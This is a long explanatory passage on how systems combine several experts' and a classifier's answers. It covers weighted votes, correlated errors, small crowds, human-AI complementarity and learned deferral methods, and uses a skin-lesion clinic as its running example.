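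With experts at 99%, 91% and 88% accuracy, the weights are 4.60, 2.31 and 1.99. The two weaker experts' weights add up to 4.30, so they can never outvote the best expert, and the optimal way to combine the three answers is to use the best expert's alone. In a plain vote, the two weaker experts win whenever they both contradict the best one. The best expert is still right in 57% of those cases, so overruling that expert loses more right answers than it gains. The plain vote is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 99% for the best expert alone, so it makes 27% more mistakes.

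If the best expert's accuracy drops from 99% to 98%, that expert's weight falls to 3.89, which is now less than the combined weight of the other two. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan note that, in general, a plain vote among three people beats the best member if any two weights add up to more than the third.

The fifth row describes the clinic with the pink spot. Dr Brandt's weight of 1.39 exceeds the other two doctors' combined 1.25, so asking all three adds no accuracy unless the clinic also counts the classifier's free answer. The classifier is 65% accurate, which gives its answer a weight of 0.62 if its errors are independent of the doctors'. The best rule is then to follow Dr Brandt unless the other two doctors and the classifier all disagree. This rule is right 82.1% of the time.

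Adding two members to a panel of several can improve its plain vote, even if both are weaker than everyone already on it. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that this happens whenever the newcomers' weights add up to more than the weight of any existing member. In their example, each existing member is right 70% of the time and the newcomers 60% and 65%. Adding the newcomers to a panel of three raises its accuracy from 78.4% to 79.6%.

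Some diagnoses are usually more likely than others before any expert sees the case. If 20% of the spots seen at a clinic are melanomas, the starting odds are 4 to 1 against melanoma, which counts as much as one "benign" vote from an expert who is right 80% of the time. The system can add this to the total as another vote. If the clinic considers a missed melanoma worse than an unnecessary biopsy, it can lower the threshold for calling a spot melanoma.

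If the weights are right for each case, a weighted vote is at least as accurate as routing, because giving one expert all the weight is one of the options. For the two specialists and the generalist described earlier, the optimal weights reproduce the router's choice, so the clinic pays for three opinions without gaining any accuracy over routing.

Real systems have to estimate the weights. Distinguishing a 99% expert from a 98% expert means detecting the difference between 10 and 20 errors in a thousand labelled cases, and the optimal rule for the third panel in the table differs from the rule for the fourth. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, makes the same point about weighted averages of numerical judgments. Whether weights reliably help depends on how precisely each judge's value can be estimated from the records, and badly estimated weights add noise.

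### Correlated errors

The calculations in the table assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the three 80% dermatologists share a single answer on half of all images, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, and judge independently on the other half. The vote is right 80% of the time on the shared half and 89.6% on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 84.8%, and half of the gain from voting is lost. Adding more experts of the same kind cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

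The earlier example with deceptive images also gave 84.8%, although those dermatologists never copied one another. They were wrong together because most of them misread the same images. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation between two dermatologists' errors is 0.5 in the textbook example and 0.25 with the deceptive images. Yet a vote of three is equally accurate in both, and as more dermatologists are added, the panel with the lower correlation does worse because its accuracy falls back towards 80%. A single correlation figure is not enough to predict how accurate a panel's vote will be.

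For averages of numerical judgments, a single figure is enough. If $J$ unbiased experts have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but $\rho\sigma^2$ always remains. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the loss as a number of independent experts, and Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for equally correlated experts:

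$$n = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and adding more can never raise the total above 2. In general, the limit is $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

Measured correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. With a correlation of 0.78, the formula would make three doctors worth less than 1.2 independent ones. But the correlation in the formula should be between the experts' *errors*, and skilled experts also agree because they are tracking the same truth. In one of the studies cited, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and the reported correlation of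 0.60 is between their forecasts, not their errors. Using such a figure in the formula may make a panel look less useful than it is.

Correlation also affects which expert to add. Suppose one expert has an error variance of 1, and the clinic can add one of two colleagues. The first colleague is equally good, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the expert's. The second is weaker, with an error variance of 1.5, but their errors are uncorrelated with the expert's. Averaging with the equally good colleague reduces the variance to 0.9, while averaging with the weaker one reduces it to about 0.63, even though a router would never select the weaker one over the others.

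Combining experts' opinions can improve accuracy more when their mistakes tend to fall on different cases than when their mistakes are independent. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with probability 90%. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. Three independent 60% voters would reach 64.8% accuracy by majority vote, but these three reach 81%. Because one voter is always wrong, a unanimous verdict must be wrong, so a rule that follows two-to-one majorities and reverses unanimous verdicts reaches 82%.

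For more ordinary panels, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting experts into blocs whose members tend to err together. The system finds the best rule within each bloc and gives the bloc a single weight based on its accuracy. If Dr Ames and Dr Costa nearly always agree, together they should count for little more than either would alone. The method is close to optimal if correlations between blocs are small.

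### The best member, a select few or everyone

A compromise between following one expert and averaging everyone is to average only the experts with the best records. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) compared the three strategies in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, using two collections of numerical judgments. One had 40 data sets from laboratory studies, in which nearly 1,400 people made 31,700 estimates of things like temperatures, distances and prices. In the other, professional economists made about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009.

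For each new question, the researchers ranked the judges by their accuracy on either the most recent question or all earlier ones. They then took the top judge's answer or averaged the answers of the top two, three, and so on up to ten. To put all the questions on one scale, they divided each strategy's error by the average error of the individual judges. The table shows how much each strategy reduced error relative to that average.

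| Whose judgment to use | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Top judge on the last question | 12% | 15% |
| Top judge on cumulative record | 25% | 10% |
| Top 2 to 10 on the last question | 34% | 26% |
| Top 2 to 10 on cumulative record | 42% | 24% |

The average of everyone's opinions beat the judge with the best cumulative record in 27 of the 40 laboratory data sets and for all six economic indicators. The average of a few top-ranked judges also clearly beat the top judge in both collections, but its advantage over the whole crowd was less certain. In the laboratory data, that advantage was statistically significant only for some group sizes, such as the seven judges with the best cumulative records. Among the economists, averaging the three who were most accurate on the last forecast was enough for a significant advantage.

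One reason the top judge did poorly is that past success is partly luck. Mannes and colleagues describe Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Choosing several good forecasters reduces the harm from being wrong about which one is best.

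People seem reluctant to average opinions even when doing so would make them more accurate. In another of the experiments, 40 students repeatedly chose between following one of 11 economists and using the average of all 11, with a bonus for accuracy. They followed a single economist 80% of the time. Their forecasts of an interest rate were off by an average of 0.55 when they followed one economist and 0.44 when they used the average of all 11.

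Mannes, Soll and Larrick's *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) led to the rule of thumb "take the top five", as Olsson and Loveday report in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (2015). Olsson and Loveday tested several ways of choosing a small group of forecasters, using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States and the euro zone. The tests covered 30 combinations of variable, region, period and forecast horizon. When they ranked forecasters on the previous four quarters, the selected group's mean squared error was on average 16% lower than the whole crowd's. Ranking them on all past quarters gave no improvement.

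The best method in that comparison started with the whole crowd and repeatedly removed the forecaster whose removal most improved the group's average on past data. This cut the error by 26% and left about ten forecasters on average. Unlike ranking individuals, this method can keep a mediocre forecaster whose errors offset other people's.

These results are evidence against always trusting the expert ranked highest overall. They are weaker evidence about routing, because the researchers chose the "best member" on general performance rather than case by case. They also concern averages of numerical estimates, where adding just one more opinion helps. A clinic that collects only "melanoma" or "benign" can't expect the same gains from a group of two.

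### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

A doctor working with an AI system is a panel of two, and the arithmetic above suggests that such a pair will struggle to beat its better member. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues that supports this. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

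Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derived the exact conditions for beating both. Suppose the final decision always follows the doctor and the AI when they agree. The team's accuracy then depends on how it settles disagreements, and it beats both members if and only if two things are true:

- When the final decision follows the doctor against the AI, the doctor is right more often than not.
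- When it follows the AI against the doctor, the AI is right more often than not.

The proof is mostly counting. Compared with always following the AI, the team gains a right answer each time it correctly sides with the doctor over the AI and loses one each time it does so wrongly. The comparison with always following the doctor works the same way. A router that sends each case to either the doctor or the AI must meet the same two conditions, since it also gives their shared answer whenever they agree.

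Neither condition requires the AI or the doctor to be especially accurate overall. The team needs some way to tell, case by case, which of them to believe. Campagner and colleagues cite a related result by Peng and colleagues, who showed that a combining rule generally cannot guarantee an improvement over both members if it uses only their overall accuracies. In the two-person vote, for example, overall accuracies can show which member is better, but they give no basis for overruling that member on a particular case.

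Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors alone and the AI alone in only three of the studies. In a study of knee scans, the doctors alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80%, and the doctors with the AI 77%. When the doctors disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer. In a study of bowel lesions, the doctors alone were right 77% of the time, the AI 73%, and the doctors with the AI 80%. When these doctors kept their own answer despite the AI's, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

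In all four studies without a joint gain, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors failed to pick out the cases where it was wrong. The largest gain, from 79% accuracy for the doctors alone to 88% with the AI, came from a study that used only 12 spinal X-ray images. The doctors in that study also broke the assumption about agreement by sometimes changing an answer that the AI had just confirmed. They changed a shared right answer to a wrong one 16 times and a shared wrong answer to a right one 10 times, but the team still gained accuracy because it settled its disagreements so well.

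## How are several answers turned into one decision?

The weighted votes described above give each expert one fixed weight for all cases. A fixed weight cannot reflect that Dr Brandt is the best judge of pink spots and Dr Ames of dark ones. It also treats all of a doctor's answers as equally reliable, although Dr Costa is far more reliable when answering "benign" than "melanoma". Several research groups have therefore built systems that learn from past cases how to combine answers. These systems can use more detail, but only if the records contain enough answers to learn it from.

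### Weights that depend on the case

Keswani and colleagues train a network that reads the case and gives every expert a weight between 0 and 1, counting the system's own classifier as one of the experts. For a yes-or-no question, the system adds up the weights of the experts who answer yes. If $D_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s weight on case $x$, and $E_j$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the total and the resulting score are

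$$s = \sum_j D_j(x)\,E_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{1-s}}$$

The system answers yes if $\hat p$ exceeds 50%, which happens when $s$ exceeds one half. The classifier contributes its probability instead of a 0 or a 1.

Suppose that for the pink spot the network gives the classifier a weight of 0.2, Dr Ames 0.1, Dr Brandt 0.5 and Dr Costa 0.2. Dr Brandt and Dr Costa say melanoma, which contributes 0.7, and the classifier's 35% adds 0.07. The formula converts the total of 0.77 to a score of 63%, so the diagnosis is melanoma. On a dark spot the network might give Dr Ames most of the weight, and the same answers would then produce "benign". The 63% is useful for training, but the clinic should not quote it to a patient as a probability, because the formula would return 27% even if the classifier and all three doctors were certain that the spot was benign.

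During training, each melanoma raises the weight of every expert who recognised it, and each benign spot lowers the weight of every expert who called it melanoma. The adjustment is large when the committee was badly wrong and small when it was clearly right. An expert who is right only when colleagues are already right therefore gains little weight, so this method can account for correlated errors, unlike log-odds weights, which assume errors are independent.

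The classifier learns at the same time as the network, so early on it is almost guessing, and the network may learn to ignore it. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving the classifier a head start. If the head start is too long, though, the classifier's training goes toward cases that the experts will handle anyway.

Asking every expert about every case is expensive, so another version draws a committee of $k$ experts at random, using the weights as probabilities, and averages their answers. With the weights above and a committee of one, Dr Brandt would decide the pink spot half the time and Dr Ames a tenth of the time.

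An artificial test shows how the random draw can make decisions worse. Keswani and colleagues generated 1,000 points in three groups of about equal size. A simple classifier can learn the labels in the first group, but the labels in the other two look random to it. Expert 1 always labels the second group correctly, Expert 2 always labels the third group correctly, and each expert guesses on the other groups.

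The classifier alone was right 67% of the time, as expected when it can learn one group and guesses on the other two. The full committee was right every time. With a committee of one, drawn at random, accuracy fell to 91%. The network had given Expert 1 some weight on part of the first group, where Expert 1 only guesses. In the full committee, the classifier's larger weight decided those cases correctly, but the random draw sometimes picked Expert 1. A guess is right half the time, so a loss of 9 percentage points means that roughly 18% of the draws picked a member who was guessing.

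Every point in this test has one perfect decider, so a good router could also score 100%. The loss therefore comes from drawing at random, not from using a single expert. Keswani and colleagues mention choosing the deciders with the largest weights instead, and note that charging a fee for each expert would also have prevented the problem.

### Learned committees against simpler ones

For a more realistic task, Keswani and colleagues classified about 25,000 Twitter posts as offensive or not. They simulated 20 experts, 15 of them less accurate on posts in African-American English and five less accurate on the other posts. When committee size was limited, each committee had five members.

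They also trained two variants meant to treat the dialects more fairly. The *balanced* variant weights both dialects equally in training, and the *minimax* variant minimises the loss on whichever dialect has the higher loss.

| Method | All posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Random committee | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Random committee from those better at the post's dialect | 88% | 93% | 86% |
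| Fixed committee with the best overall records | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Learned committee | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Learned committee, balanced | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Learned committee, minimax | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Learned committee, minimax, five draws | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The learned committee beat the classifier and both random committees but scored four percentage points below the fixed committee. The fixed committee uses an older crowdsourcing method by Hongwei Li and Qiang Liu, which gives each expert a single reliability figure and sends every post to the same few experts. That method scored 67% on the three groups of points, where no expert was good at all three. On the posts, some of the 20 simulated experts were accurate on both dialects, and their errors were independent within each dialect. Five independent experts who are each right 90% of the time reach 99% by plain vote, so case-by-case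 weights could add little.

Keswani and colleagues object that the fixed committee sends all the work to its few members. Their own training method ignores each expert's answer on a random fifth of the training posts, to spread the work and keep any single expert from dominating.

The minimax variant's 98% is harder to explain. If both versions reach their best possible solution, training for the worse-off dialect should not give a lower average loss than training for the average itself. The plain version probably did not reach its best solution, so the six-point gap may be due more to how the training went than to the benefits of fairness.

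Keswani and colleagues then paid 170 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label 1,471 posts, with about ten workers labelling each post. The workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 98% and averaged 77%. The learned system scored 85%, compared with 78% for its classifier alone, but a simple majority vote among the workers who labelled each post scored about 87%. That two-point difference is within the margin of error, so the learned weights had no visible advantage over counting everyone equally.

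The likely reason is a lack of data, since each worker labelled only 50 to 100 posts. On average, a worker was 7 to 9 points more accurate on one dialect than on the other, but with so few posts, luck alone would produce average gaps of roughly 7 to 10 points even if every worker were equally good at both. Small committees were affected most. The version that draws its members needed about 60 draws per post to match the classifier.

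### Merging a label with a classifier's probabilities

A doctor usually gives one diagnosis, while a classifier gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) credits Gavin Kerrigan, Padhraic Smyth and Mark Steyvers with a 2021 method that combines the two using a *confusion matrix*, a table that records, for each true label, how often a person gives each possible answer.

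Bayes' rule shows how the merger works. If $m_y$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$ and $h$ is the person's answer, then

$$P(y \mid m, h) \propto m_y \times P(h \mid y)$$

The second factor comes from the confusion matrix. The system multiplies the two factors for each label and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

Suppose the clinic distinguishes three diagnoses: harmless mole, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and melanoma (a more dangerous one). For one image, the classifier rates a mole as most likely, but Dr Costa says basal cell carcinoma. The clinic's records show that Dr Costa often gives that answer for melanomas too, but hardly ever for moles.

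| True diagnosis | Classifier's probability | How often Dr Costa says "basal cell carcinoma" | Product | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 40% | 30% | 0.12 | 57% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 38% |
| Harmless mole | 50% | 2% | 0.01 | 5% |

The merged diagnosis is melanoma, which neither the classifier nor Dr Costa had ranked first. Dr Costa's answer practically rules out a mole, and the classifier gives melanoma four times the probability of basal cell carcinoma. A router or a vote between the two could only have returned "mole" or "basal cell carcinoma".

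This calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. If an overconfident classifier had given a mole a 99% probability, with the remaining 1% split in the same proportions as before, the merged probability of a mole would still be 83% despite Dr Costa's strong evidence against one, and the diagnosis would still be a mole.

The formula also assumes that, among images with the same true diagnosis, Dr Costa's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If both tend to misread pale melanomas, the system counts the same mistake twice. The formula can include more doctors by multiplying in one factor for each, but each doctor needs a separate confusion matrix. With seven kinds of lesion, a matrix has 49 entries, and there may be only a handful of past cases for estimating the entries for rare diagnoses.

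### Letting a network learn the merging rule

A neural network can learn to merge answers without a hand-written rule. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans (LECOMH)* (Zhang, Wells and Carneiro, 2023) describes a system that either uses its classifier alone or merges the classifier's output with the answers of one or more people. Its 2024 successor, LECODU, can also use people's answers without the classifier. With up to three people available, LECODU has seven options: the classifier alone, the classifier with one, two or three people, or one, two or three people alone.

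LECODU trains two networks together. A selection network takes the image as input and gives each option a probability. A small merging network then takes the classifier's probabilities and the chosen people's labels, with zeros in place of the labels of anyone left out, and produces the final answer. As in top-$k$ deferral, the system sets the number of people to ask before any of them answers.

The training loss adds a charge for each person:

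$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_j g_j(x)\, n_j$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is the probability of option $j$, $n_j$ is the number of people it requires, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each answer. If the selection network gives 80% to the classifier alone, 15% to the classifier with one person and 5% to the classifier with three, the expected number of people is 0.3. Raising $\lambda$ makes the system use fewer people.

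LECODU selects how many people to consult, but not which ones. It draws them at random and shuffles their answers, so the merging network cannot match answers to people. At the clinic, if two doctors voted for melanoma and one for benign, the network could not distinguish a dissent by Dr Brandt from one by Dr Ames. Zhang and colleagues list this as a weakness because real people differ, but it keeps training simple and avoids tracking individuals.

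The tests of LECODU used two collections with real human answers. CIFAR-10H adds about 51 people's labels to each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue, each labelled by three pathologists with one of four diagnoses. The classifier alone was right on 97.4% of the photographs and 82.4% of the tissue images. The table shows accuracy at two budgets of human answers per image.

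| System | CIFAR-10H, 0.2 answers | CIFAR-10H, 1 answer | Chaoyang, 0.2 answers | Chaoyang, 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven methods that defer to one random person | 98.2% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 92.9% |
| Verma and colleagues' router | 96.5% | 95.5% | 75.6% | 99.8% |
| LECOMH | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| LECODU | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 99.9% |

On CIFAR-10H, 2,000 human answers cut the system's mistakes from 259 to 117, and collecting more answers hardly helped. Those 2,000 answers covered at most a fifth of the photographs but removed more than half of the mistakes, so the selection network must have been good at picking out photographs the classifier was likely to get wrong.

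The methods that defer to one person fell to 95.2% accuracy at the larger budget because they had to adopt a person's answer on every photograph, and people were less accurate than the classifier. A sensible router would have stopped deferring before that point, so it is fairer to compare each method's best result in the tests, which was 98.2% for deferral to one person and 99.0% for LECODU.

Even people who are much less accurate than the classifier can help. In a simulation where each person was right about 80% of the time and the classifier 96.6%, LECODU reached 98.9% accuracy with an average of 0.2 human answers per image. When the simulated people were right only half the time, the gain almost vanished, with LECODU scoring 96.1% using one human answer per image and the classifier scoring 95.9% alone.

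The Chaoyang results look almost too good. The classifier was wrong on about 252 of the 1,435 test images. With 287 human answers, LECODU was wrong on only about 27. Unless the merging network also improved the classifier's unaided answers, at least 225 of the 287 human answers must have been for images that the classifier got wrong. None of the methods that defer to a single person came close, and LECODU did much worse when the same research group tested it again.

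### One named expert, with or without the classifier

That later test appears in Zhang and colleagues' paper on coverage. Their system, CL2DC, is the one described earlier that chooses between the classifier, one expert, and the classifier merged with one expert. Unlike LECODU, it chooses a particular person. Its merging network takes the classifier's probabilities, the expert's answer and the expert's identity, so it can learn the equivalent of a separate confusion matrix for each doctor.

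CL2DC also replaces the price $\lambda$ with a target for coverage, because small changes in the price could make earlier systems jump between asking people about everything and asking them about nothing. If the target is $\varepsilon$ and the system currently gives the classifier-only option an average probability of $\bar g$, training adds the penalty

$$\beta\,\big[\max(0,\ \varepsilon - \bar g)\big]^2$$

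With a coverage target of 60%, a system at 50% coverage gets a penalty of $0.01\beta$, and one at 65% gets none. The factor $\beta$ grows during training, so training first prioritizes accuracy and then moves the system towards the target.

Zhang and colleagues compared CL2DC with LECODU and with the one-vs-all or softmax type of router that Verma and colleagues developed. They trained each system for several coverage targets and plotted accuracy against coverage. The figures below are areas under those curves, which amount to accuracy averaged over coverage levels from 0 to 100%.

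| Data | Experts | Router | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Three simulated specialists | 78.84 | 81.17 | 88.88 |
| Skin lesions | Two simulated, each about 90% accurate | 89.55 | 90.15 | 91.49 |
| Galaxies | Two simulated, each about 90% accurate | 92.38 | 92.67 | 93.57 |
| MiceBone | Eight annotators, 84% to 86% | 82.31 | 82.47 | 85.27 |
| Chaoyang | Two pathologists, 88% and 91% | 83.02 | 82.89 | 84.79 |
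| Chaoyang | Three pathologists, 88%, 91% and 99% | 87.93 | 85.71 | 88.91 |
| Chest X-rays | Three readers, 80%, 89% and 94% | 90.14 | 88.19 | 91.53 |

The router and LECODU differ in whom they ask as well as how many people they ask, so their columns don't give a clean comparison of routing with combining. LECODU scored 2.3 points higher on CIFAR-100, and the router scored 2.2 points higher on Chaoyang with three pathologists. The router can learn to send every difficult image to the pathologist with 99% accuracy, but when LECODU asks one person, it reaches that pathologist only a third of the time.

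The two Chaoyang rows support this explanation. With only the two weaker pathologists, the systems performed almost equally well. Adding the stronger third pathologist raised the router's figure by 4.9 points and LECODU's by 2.8. The router also did clearly better on the chest X-rays, where one reader was again better than the others. On MiceBone, where the eight annotators were about equally accurate, the systems' results were nearly the same.

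Equal coverage does not mean equal cost either, because LECODU may send each deferred image to several people, while the router sends it to only one. These curves therefore do not show how well each system would perform for the same money.

The CIFAR-100 result also doesn't show that combining beats good routing. LECODU, which doesn't try to find the right specialist, beat a router that was evidently poor at finding it. Each simulated specialist was perfect on about a third of the categories and wrong half the time on the others, and together the three covered every category. If no image went to the classifier, a router that always recognised the category would score 100%. The classifier alone scored 73%, so a system that chose images at random, sent each to the right specialist and left the rest to the classifier would average about 87% over all coverage levels. The tested router averaged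 79%.

On Chaoyang, the classifier scored 72.65%, and sending randomly chosen images to the pathologist with 99% accuracy would average about 85.8%. LECODU's 85.71% is no better than that, and the router's 87.93% is only slightly better, so neither system was very good at choosing which images to defer.

### Who decided what counted as right?

Another problem with the Chaoyang comparison is that the three pathologists who served as the experts also supplied the reference labels, because Zhang and colleagues treated their majority answer as the truth. A plain vote of all three would therefore have scored 100%. Two pathologists could also never be counted wrong on the same image, since their shared answer would have become the reference, so the test could not detect correlated errors, the main threat to a panel.

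The 99% figure needs the same caution. The other two pathologists were "wrong" on 9% and 12% of images, so they disagreed with each other on about 21%. On each of those images, the third pathologist settled the reference label by siding with one of them. The third pathologist may well be the best of the three, but the figure measures how often they were in the majority. A router that learns to follow this pathologist is partly learning whose answer decided the reference label.

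Majority votes also supplied the reference labels for MiceBone and the chest X-rays. For LECODU's Chaoyang test, the 2024 paper describes the images only by whether two or all three pathologists agreed. If the majority answer was also the reference there, asking all three guaranteed an answer that matched it, which would help explain why the accuracies were so close to 100%.

Removing options from CL2DC gives a cleaner comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained one version that could only use the classifier alone or adopt an expert's answer, and another that could only use the classifier alone or merge its answer with an expert's. Both versions could choose which expert to ask, but asked at most one per image.

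| Version of CL2DC | Galaxies | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the expert's answer | 92.37 | 84.05 |
| Merges the expert's answer with the classifier's | 92.80 | 84.45 |
| Can do either | 93.57 | 85.27 |

When the number of people was fixed at one, merging beat adopting by only 0.4 points, and having both options added another 0.8. The ranking also varied with coverage. On MiceBone, the version that adopts answers did better above 60% coverage. These gains are modest, but they require no extra human answers because the classifier's opinion is already available.

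Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of simulated specialists on CIFAR-100. Adding a third specialist improved the results markedly, because it covered the categories the first two had left out. Increasing the number from three to about 50 improved them very little further. CL2DC never asks more than one person about an image, so extra experts help only if they know something the existing ones do not.

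### Correcting an answer instead of adopting it

Numerical answers allow a finer kind of merging, because a system can shift a number up or down. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, the October 2026 paper with the weather model that always forecasts too high, Montreuil and colleagues study a system that makes one forecast after another. In each round it has its own free forecast $h$. It can use that forecast, or it can pay one expert for an answer $M$ and adjust it:

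$$\hat Y = M + \Delta(M - h)$$

The correction $\Delta$ depends on how far the expert's answer lies from the system's own forecast. In the experiments, it is a cubic function of this difference, with four coefficients that the system fixes before it sees the answer. The simplest correction subtracts a constant bias from the expert's answer. Another subtracts half the disagreement, so if the system forecasts 18 degrees and the expert says 24, the final forecast is 21, the average of the two. The final forecast can therefore combine the system's opinion with the expert's, even though the system asks only one expert.

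A special case of one of the paper's examples shows how correcting an expert's answer can change the decision to buy it. The true value is either 0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, the free forecast is 0, and the expert's answer is always 0.3 too high. The free forecast and the expert's raw answer both have a squared error of 0.09, so a router that must adopt the answer unchanged would never pay for it. Subtracting 0.3 from the answer removes the error entirely, so a router that can make this correction could have reason to pay.

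Learning the corrections while deciding which experts to consult is difficult because early corrections are poor and can make a useful expert seem not worth the fee. If the system then stops asking that expert, it never gets the data to improve the correction. To address this, Montreuil and colleagues estimate how much of the past error came from unfinished corrections and give a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain. The system also keeps two corrections for each expert, one based on that expert's own record and the other on everyone's, and shifts weight towards whichever has worked better. The shared correction helps when a new expert arrives.

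They compare the learning system with an ideal one that already knows the best expert and the best permitted correction for each round, but must also choose them before seeing the answer. They prove that, if the best corrections and their errors follow the assumed mathematical form, the learning system's total extra loss grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its extra loss per round shrinks towards zero.

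The experiments used one artificial series and three weather series, from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The experts were simulated sensors for Melbourne and forecasting models for Jena and Delhi. Montreuil and colleagues compared their method with seven others that adopt experts' answers unchanged. Cost here means squared error plus fees.

| Series | With corrections | Best of seven methods without | Reduction in cost |
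|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
| Delhi | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

The comparison on the Jena data was also repeated at six different fees. The method with corrections had the lowest cost at every fee, but its advantage shrank from about 8% at the lowest fee to 0.2% at fifty times that fee, where it bought an answer in only 0.1% of rounds.

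Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from the elaborate rule for choosing which experts to ask. When Montreuil and colleagues gave a simpler router the same corrections, it matched their own router on three of the four series and did worse on the fourth, Delhi.

The method needs the true outcome after every round, including rounds in which it consulted no experts. A weather service can meet this requirement by measuring the temperature each day. A clinic does not biopsy every spot it calls benign, so its corrections would have to be learned from a smaller and less representative set of cases.

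## How can a system choose the number of experts before anyone answers?

A clinic that wants several opinions on the pink spot can message all the dermatologists it needs at once and decide after one round of replies, but it then has to choose the panel from the image alone. If it always asks the same number of doctors, it will pay for unnecessary opinions on ordinary brown moles or get too few on difficult spots. LECODU avoids this by using the image to choose the number of experts, but it picks them at random. Other methods also choose which experts to ask, using estimates of how likely each one is to be right.

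### Panels that should include the best expert

Verma and colleagues choose panels with conformal prediction, which Bary and colleagues use to produce a set of plausible diagnoses. In Verma and colleagues' system, the set contains experts instead. The developers pick an error rate, say 10%, and aim for a panel that at least 90% of the time includes the best expert, meaning the one most likely to be right on that case.

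The guarantee holds only on average over all cases, so the panel could include the best expert for 99% of brown moles but only 60% of pink spots. Including the best expert also doesn't ensure that the panel's vote will be right. In the earlier example with two specialists and a generalist, a panel of all three always includes the best expert, but its plain vote is less accurate than that expert alone.

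The simpler of the two versions needs past cases that every expert has answered. For each case, the system ranks the experts by their estimated chance of being right, from highest to lowest. It then adds up the estimates from the top until it has included everyone who answered correctly. Next, it finds the total that was large enough in 90% of the past cases. For a new image, it ranks the experts in the same way and invites them from the top until their estimates reach that total.

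Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for Dr Brandt, 0.7 for Dr Costa and 0.6 for Dr Ames. If only Dr Brandt was right about a past image, its total is 0.8. If Dr Ames was right too, the total is 2.1, even if Dr Costa was wrong, because the system adds every estimate down the list to Dr Ames's.

A lucky guess by a weak expert can therefore make the panel larger than necessary. For example, suppose one expert in a pool of ten is always right and the other nine guess among ten labels. Each guesser, including the lowest-ranked, is right 10% of the time. To include every correct expert in 90% of cases, the system has to invite the top nine, so the clinic pays nine experts even though only one gives a useful opinion.

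Verma and colleagues' second version, which they call regularised, invites expert $j$ if

$$s_j(x) + \beta\,\big[s_j(x) - \kappa\big] > 1 - \lambda$$

where $s_j(x)$ is the expert's estimated chance of being right. Estimates above $\kappa$ earn a bonus and estimates below it a penalty. The developers set $\kappa$ so that about 90% of the estimates for correct experts in past cases are at least that high. They choose $\beta$ to keep the panels small, and then adjust $\lambda$ until the panels miss no more than 10% of the correct experts on average. Rearranging the formula shows that it amounts to a single cutoff:

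$$s_j(x) > \frac{1-\lambda+\beta\kappa}{1+\beta}$$

The simpler version treats a case as a failure if the panel misses any correct expert. The regularised version counts missing one of four correct experts as a quarter of a failure, so a lucky guesser has less influence on the size of the panel. However, this version limits the share of correct experts that the panel misses, whereas the original aim was to include the best expert.

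### The test with ten simulated experts

Verma and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten simulated experts and an error rate of 10%. Each expert was perfect on certain labels. On the remaining labels, the experts were always wrong in one setting and guessed in the other. An ideal panel would contain exactly the experts who were perfect on the photograph's true label.

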